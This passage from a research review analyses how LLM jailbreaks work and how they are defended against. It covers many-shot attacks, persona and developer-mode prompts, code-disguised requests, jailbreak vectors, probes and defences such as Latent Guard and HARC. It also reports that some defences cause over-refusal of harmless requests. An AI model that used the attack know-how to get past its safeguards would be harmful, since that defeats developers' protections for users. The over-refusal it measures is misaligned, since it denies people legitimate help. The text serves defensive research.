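The drift is evidence about the inside of the model, but on every account a model about to comply will have different activations from one about to refuse. The drift was measured at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations mostly follow refusal and not harm, so it doesn't show that the examples made the request look harmless. A more decisive test, which the paper's main experiments don't include, would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and check whether its activations move in the same direction. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that many harmless examples can improve a model about as much as fine-tuning does, but similar results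 don't show that the two methods work in the same way.

Another possible explanation is that many-shot attacks distract the model from the harmful request. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the request declines as an attack develops, in both many-shot and suffix attacks. But any long prompt could reduce attention to the request, so testing this explanation requires a comparison with harmless text of the same length.

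### Mitigations that double as tests

Researchers have tried several ways of blocking many-shot attacks. The table gives the percentage of unwanted answers with and without each one. The tests used different requests and different numbers of examples, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

| Mitigation | Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals placed before the attack (Anil and colleagues) | Claude 2.0, harmful requests | 61% | 54% |
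| Warnings placed before and after the attack (Anil and colleagues) | Claude 2.0, harmful requests | 61% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on attacks (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests | 44% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on attacks (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Llama 3.1 8B, insults | 96% | 0% |
| One refusal placed after the request (Chen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests | 63.5% | 4.2% |
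| One refusal placed after the request (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4o, harmful requests | 10.2% | 4.5% |

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) contradicts the earlier finding that training can't change the slope. Fine-tuning on about 4,000 conversations, some of them attacks that end in an appropriate reply, flattened the slope on all four test sets and often eliminated it. Afterward, the model learned a harmless number task from examples as well as before and refused fewer harmless requests.

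Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to training on attacks that use invented role markers to imitate those in the chat template. Their training attacks were also longer, with up to 65 examples compared with Anil and colleagues' ten, which could have mattered as much. They tested only one small model, on attacks with at most 48 examples, and the slope remained on one test set. From that slope, they estimate that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, more than fit in the model's context.

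If the result holds for larger models, Arora and colleagues' finding about priors describes the training developers had used up to then, not a limit on what training can do. The Bayesian account can fit this result, because a model could learn that a transcript supplied by a user is no evidence about how the model itself should behave. But the account fits a flat slope as easily as a steep one, so it doesn't explain either.

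Chen and colleagues present the success of their single refusal as support for the fine-tuning account, on the grounds that it acts as a corrective training step. It also stopped attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation, cutting one such attack on Llama from 77% to zero, although these don't rely on a long list of examples. A defence that works this broadly says little about the mechanism of many-shot attacks in particular. And a refusal placed after the request can't pull the request's own activations back, so it has to act on what comes later. (The paper gives the 63.5% figure for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another.)

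The position of the refusal is more informative. Placing it at the start of the attack left the success rate at 58.0%, while placing it in the middle cut the rate to 42.5%. Both positions come before the request, so the comparison is a fair test of order. Order makes no difference in the simplest Bayesian account or in the averaging-head model. A sequence of training steps could give later examples more influence, but so could a tendency of attention to favour recent text.

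### What would tell the accounts apart

All of these accounts predict that more examples produce more compliance, so observing that trend again can't show which account is right. They make different predictions about what happens when a researcher intervenes.

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Steering and examples add together in the log-odds | Confirmed for five personas in Llama 3.1 8B |
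| Copying heads | Ablating the heads stops the attack | Only from a related attack |
| Implicit fine-tuning | Examples shift activations in the same direction as real training on them | Steady drift, without the comparison to a trained model |

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) examines a related jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. In Llama 2 7B, ablating certain "continuation heads" made the attack succeed less often, and ablating certain "safety heads" made it succeed more often. If the same heads were shown to drive many-shot attacks, the copying account would have the causal evidence it lacks. The accounts could also all be right, since attention heads might carry out something like a training step whose effect on the output resembles Bayesian updating.

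### Is "it continues the pattern" an explanation?

Participant 10's claim has held up well where researchers have tested its predictions. Compliance rises with the number of examples, and changing the format doesn't stop the attack. When Anil and colleagues replaced the usual speaker labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange", the activations at those words came to resemble those at the real labels within a few examples, which suggests that the pattern alone is enough for the model to represent the speaker's role. This gives some support to Participant 17's idea that models track whose turn it is, although Ackerman and Panickssery failed to stop attacks by strengthening that signal.

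The claim is weaker on what the examples should contain. A narrow set of examples failed and a broad one worked, so success depends on which pattern the model continues, which the claim doesn't specify. The narrow set fits both "this assistant answers questions about discrimination" and "this assistant answers anything." The Bayesian account at least explains why breadth should help, because varied examples are evidence for the second pattern over the first.

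The claim is still more than a description, because it names a cause that people can vary, and varying it has the predicted effect. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, gives much the same explanation in more technical terms when it calls the attack a special case of in-context learning. The claim is also less likely to be wrong than the other folk explanations, because it doesn't require the model to be fooled, distracted or in character.

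Participant 10 identified the right cause, that the model continues a pattern, before any measurement had confirmed it. But he had no way of knowing how strong the effect was or what could weaken it. His explanation would fit an attack whose success rises steeply with more examples or barely rises at all, training that stops the attack or only delays it, and several different mechanisms.

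## Predicting and repairing failures with each kind of knowledge

A developer needs to know how well the next attack will work and what would stop it, and Participant 10 couldn't say either. If mechanistic accounts give researchers a better understanding than jailbreakers have, researchers should be better at predicting which attacks will succeed and designing repairs that stop attacks they haven't seen.

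### One mechanism or many

Prediction would be easiest if all jailbreaks worked the same way inside the model, because lessons from one attack would apply to the rest. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether jailbreaks share a mechanism.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran the same harmful requests with and without a given kind of jailbreak. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at the end of the instruction and averaged the differences over $N$ requests:

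$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{jailbreak}} - \mathbf{a}_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

This "jailbreak vector" records how attacks of kind $j$ shift the activations in a middle layer. Ball and colleagues took successful attacks, mostly of other kinds, and subtracted the vector at every token. In four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 4.5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length only reduced it to between 57% and 71%. In the three models where they could test it, the vector from adversarial suffixes stopped every attack, including role-play. They conclude that very different jailbreaks may share a mechanism.

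Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. They trained probes to predict from the last token of a prompt, before the model replied, whether the attempt would succeed. Half of the attempts in the data succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On methods included in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five open models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as not safety-tuned, was consistently easier to predict. They conclude that different methods exploit different features of the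 model.

Both results can be true, because jailbreaks could start in different ways and all end by weakening refusal. Pushing the activations back towards refusal would then stop most of them, while a probe that had learned the early signs of one method would miss another.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this picture. It measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful attack. A persona prompt weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Automatic rewriting lowered the harmfulness signal while refusal stayed active, and disguising the request as code weakened both. Once the model was writing its answer, the activations for the persona and rewriting attacks resembled those for ordinary harmful text, as if the model had detected the harm too late. The paper also states that successful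 attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, which doesn't fit its own result for rewriting.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast between kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hateful or violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, while the refusal directions averaged 0.89. The model seems to refuse all these requests in much the same way, even though it represents their harms differently.

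Both main results are weaker than they look. Subtracting a jailbreak vector might stop attacks only because it pushes the model to refuse, as all 11 of Joad and colleagues' directions did. To identify what the vectors share, Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from them. Subtracting the altered vectors from Vicuna 13B let 48% of attacks succeed, up from 2%, so Ball and colleagues argue that hiding the harm is central to most jailbreaks. But they had computed the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and checked it by showing that it could cause refusal. Zhao and colleagues' separate harmfulness and refusal directions can both cause refusal, so the removed component may have represented harm, refusal or a mixture. In MPT 7B, removing it made almost no difference. Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen 14B's score on MMLU, the test of general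 knowledge, by up to 16 points, and this was the model on which the method stopped attacks most reliably.

The probes might have learned to recognise methods instead of mechanisms. The median method succeeded 4% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and the best one 40%, so a probe could do well by identifying which method a prompt used. That shortcut would fail on a new method even if it worked by the same mechanism. Kirch and colleagues nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers by using the probes to change the models' activations, which shows that the probes had detected something that affects compliance. But those tests used plain harmful requests, so they don't show that each jailbreak method has its own mechanism.

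For prediction, the poor performance on new methods matters whatever its cause, because unfamiliar attacks are where understanding should help most.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If attacks differ so much, it may be more realistic to ask why a particular prompt worked. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, developed a method for this called LOCA. The researcher starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then looks for a few internal changes that make the jailbreak fail. Each change affects one token along one feature direction $v$, taken from a sparse autoencoder:

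$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{jailbreak}} - v v^\top h_{\text{jailbreak}} + v v^\top h_{\text{plain}}$$

Each change sets a token's reading on that feature to the reading for a matching token in the plain request and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ the same. The program estimates which change would bring the probabilities for the first word of the reply closest to those for the plain request. It makes that change and then recalculates, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

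In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes were enough on average to restore refusal. The Gemma and Qwen models needed about nine to twelve, usually in later layers. Kumar and Ahuja adapted two earlier methods to the same task, but these generally failed even after 20 changes. Both averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose every change at the start.

In one example, the jailbreak told Llama that it was in a special mode for developers. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal: strengthening a feature that is active after harmful requests and weakening one that is active after requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt had suppressed refusal and made the request seem like harmless programming. A jailbreaker might similarly say that the model misperceived the request, but Kumar and Ahuja had shown that changing these features changed the outcome.

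They then analysed the same jailbreak in an early layer, where it took five changes to restore the refusal. The first weakened a feature with no clear meaning. The last strengthened a feature that is most active on harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja say that they have probably misinterpreted this feature. They had found a precise way to stop the attack without knowing why it worked, which puts them in much the same position as Participant 19 with his powders and potions.

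Another result makes the individual changes harder to interpret. A jailbreak and its plain request usually differ in length, so the researchers had to choose which tokens to match. Matching them at random worked about as well as matching them by position or similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in a refused request carry similar information about safety. If so, a successful change may show that the jailbreak lacked this information, but not which words removed it.

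The main measure in the LOCA evaluation also counts a refusal as restored when the reply's first word matches that of the original refusal. In about 10% of the eligible cases on Llama, the jailbroken reply already began with that word, sometimes because the model opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. LOCA still did better than the earlier methods in a check of full replies to 50 prompts. But it can only be used once someone has a working jailbreak, so it explains why a jailbreak succeeded without predicting which ones will. Researchers could turn it into a predictive test by rewording the jailbreak and checking whether the same few changes still stop it.

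### Do jailbreakers predict better?

There seems to be no published study in which jailbreakers predicted which attacks would work before trying them. Yu and colleagues' user study scored people on the answers they got, and Inie and colleagues asked people to explain what they were doing. Someone could use Kirch and colleagues' materials to test prediction by showing jailbreakers prompts made with a method they had never used and asking which ones would work on a given model. Their accuracy could then be compared with that of probes not trained on that method. Since the probes did so badly, the jailbreakers might well be more accurate.

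The closest evidence comes from studies of human and automated attackers. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), experts who choose which known techniques to combine do far better than random search, although *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) forecasts that people will become less effective as models surpass them. Choosing a good combination involves an implicit prediction about what will work, but an expert can base that choice on what has worked before, without correctly understanding why.

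Accurate predictions alone wouldn't show that a jailbreaker understands safety training. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses repeated sampling to forecast how likely a model is to give dangerous instructions in response to the worst of many future queries. In one set of tests, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an error of 0.29 from assuming that the worst query so far would remain the worst. The method extrapolates from how often the model has given such answers, without any theory of refusal. To count as evidence of understanding, a jailbreaker's predictions would have to be accurate where extrapolation fails, for instance when someone removes the part of a prompt that supposedly makes it work.

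### Repairs that start from the inside

Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags any request with a positive score. Setting it up took only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It needs no second model and gives its result before the chat model starts to reply.

Because it uses the same score, Latent Guard caught the 42% to 75% of successful persuasive prompts that the three chat models still represented as harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught 0% to 18%. Latent Guard was also better at recognising harmless requests that the chat models had wrongly refused. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on up to 400 examples of harmful compliance, the model began to accept harmful requests, but its harmfulness scores for them hardly changed, so Latent Guard could still flag them.

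The results were worse on ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people had sent to a chatbot.

| Detector | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.4% | 47.2% |
| Latent Guard in Llama 3 8B | 16.5% | 31.7% |
| Latent Guard in Qwen2 7B | 19.9% | 34.0% |
| Latent Guard in Llama 2 7B | 64.7% | 72.7% |

A service that blocked every flagged message would refuse between a sixth and two thirds of harmless messages. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions would also miss more harmful messages than Llama Guard 3. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the narrow set of examples behind the detector, which fits their finding that harmfulness directions vary between categories. On another test set, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of harmful messages, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the same source, such as 50 sexual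 ones, raised this to 83% to 95%. These figures cover only harmful messages, so they don't show whether the extra examples also caused more false alarms.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, changes the model itself. If some jailbreaks work because a model can represent harm without refusing, then training the two signals to appear together should stop them. For harmful requests, Chua and colleagues penalise the model whenever either signal falls below a chosen margin $m$:

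$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

Each $p$ is the cosine similarity between the activation and the relevant direction. With an invented margin of 0.5, a jailbreak that leaves harm at 0.6 but pushes refusal down to 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.4, because refusal is 0.4 below the margin and harm is above it. For harmless requests, the penalty applies when either signal is above zero. The method applies the same penalties while the model writes its answer, to catch attacks that hide the harm at first. It also trains the model on written refusals and penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour on harmless requests.

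HARC was tested against persuasion, automatic rewriting, nested fiction and requests disguised as code. The table gives average attack success and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model refused. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are earlier methods that also alter a model's internal representations.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks that succeed | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong refusals | Qwen 2.5 7B: attacks that succeed | Qwen 2.5 7B: wrong refusals |
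|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

HARC stands out for blocking most attacks while reducing wrong refusals, though it didn't have the highest block rate. RepBend made Qwen almost impossible to jailbreak by making it refuse every harmless request in the test. On a second set of harmless requests, HARC raised wrong refusals in Llama from 7.4% to 8.1% and lowered them in Qwen. Average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed in either model.

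The supervised fine-tuning used the same data as HARC, so the difference between them must come from the method. Chua and colleagues attribute it to the coupling, but HARC's penalty for drifting on harmless requests could also have contributed, since the supervised fine-tuning had no such penalty.

Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to stop, with their success rate falling only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues can explain this from their measurements, since such requests produce little of either signal and so give the training almost nothing to strengthen. Developing a repair by trial and error wouldn't provide an explanation of which attacks it should miss.

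Someone with access to the weights could undo HARC's robustness by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues also didn't test HARC against attackers who designed prompts specifically to get around it.

### Repairs that start from jailbreakers' reports

Developers patch the exact wording of popular jailbreak prompts. In a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues didn't expect copied prompts to work well, so they rewrote them and kept the underlying ideas. Most of the 67 techniques they tested came from published papers, code repositories, and the forums and chat servers where jailbreakers share methods. They combined these techniques into 1,500 attacks and tried them on four commercial models in July 2026. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of serious misuse.

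Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had many universal jailbreaks, so fixes to individual prompts had evidently not dealt with the methods behind them. Anthropic's early repair for role-play in Claude v1.3 was similarly narrow. Progress in one area also need not carry over to others. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they produced at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas. Timm and colleagues don't report what changed between the versions, or whether outside reports prompted the changes.

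The other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had no universal jailbreaks in these tests. Broad protection against publicly known methods is therefore possible, but it's unclear from the tests how much of it is due to jailbreakers' reports. The companies could have used the reports as training examples, built general filters, or found the same weaknesses themselves. The study also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Many skilled jailbreakers work this way, so a determined person might still succeed.

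A report of a jailbreak can be useful even if the explanation attached to it is wrong. Latent Guard improved greatly once Zhao and colleagues added examples of the harms it had been missing. Chua and colleagues similarly propose fixing HARC's main weakness by including disguised requests when computing the directions. In both cases, the researchers know how to use the examples but need someone to find them, and a jailbreaker who discovers a new kind of attack can provide them.

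A repair can also succeed without a correct account of the mechanism. The suffix defence, which weakened a few strong attention contributions, came from a specific diagnosis, but the single refusal that blocked many-shot attacks would have been worth trying under several different theories.

### Open models and deployed systems

Researchers and jailbreakers often work on different kinds of systems. To measure or change activations, outside researchers need a model whose weights they can download, and most choose small ones. Ball and colleagues studied models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Kirch and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion, and Kumar and Ahuja studied models with 2 to 27 billion. Jailbreakers also attack commercial services, which run much more powerful models and can add filters and hidden reasoning.

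Size alone may not be a serious problem. Chua and colleagues extended their work to a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. In the larger Llama, harm and refusal were easiest to separate at about the same relative depth as in the smaller one, and HARC again blocked most attacks. But before HARC was applied, requests disguised as code succeeded 68.8% of the time against the larger Llama, compared with 35.0% against the smaller one, so models can look similar internally and still fail at very different rates.

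The other parts of a deployed system make a bigger difference. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers screen the user's input, the model's reasoning and its output, using either the text or the model's activations, so that one safeguard can catch what another misses. When an attack on such a system fails, the model may have refused or one of the filters may have blocked it. Successful attacks are just as ambiguous, since Timm and colleagues note that encoding a request can put it in a form that safety training covered less well or help it past an external safeguard. When a researcher runs an open model alone, only the first explanation is possible.

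Experiments on open models can't refute a jailbreaker's claim to have got past a commercial service's filter, because they don't include the filter. Success against a well-defended service doesn't confirm a jailbreaker's theory about refusal either, since the model might have been willing to answer all along and only the filter blocked it. When a closed service hides the model's reasoning, jailbreakers also can't check that reasoning for the effect they think they had.

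Comparing the track records of researchers and jailbreakers directly would be unfair to both, because researchers have tested their accounts on fixed models they can take apart, while jailbreakers have developed their skill on systems that change without notice. Developers are best placed to compare the two because they have access to the weights, the filters and the model's full reasoning. They could ask a red-teamer to predict which safeguard an attack will defeat and which rewording will make it fail, then check both predictions against what happened inside the system.
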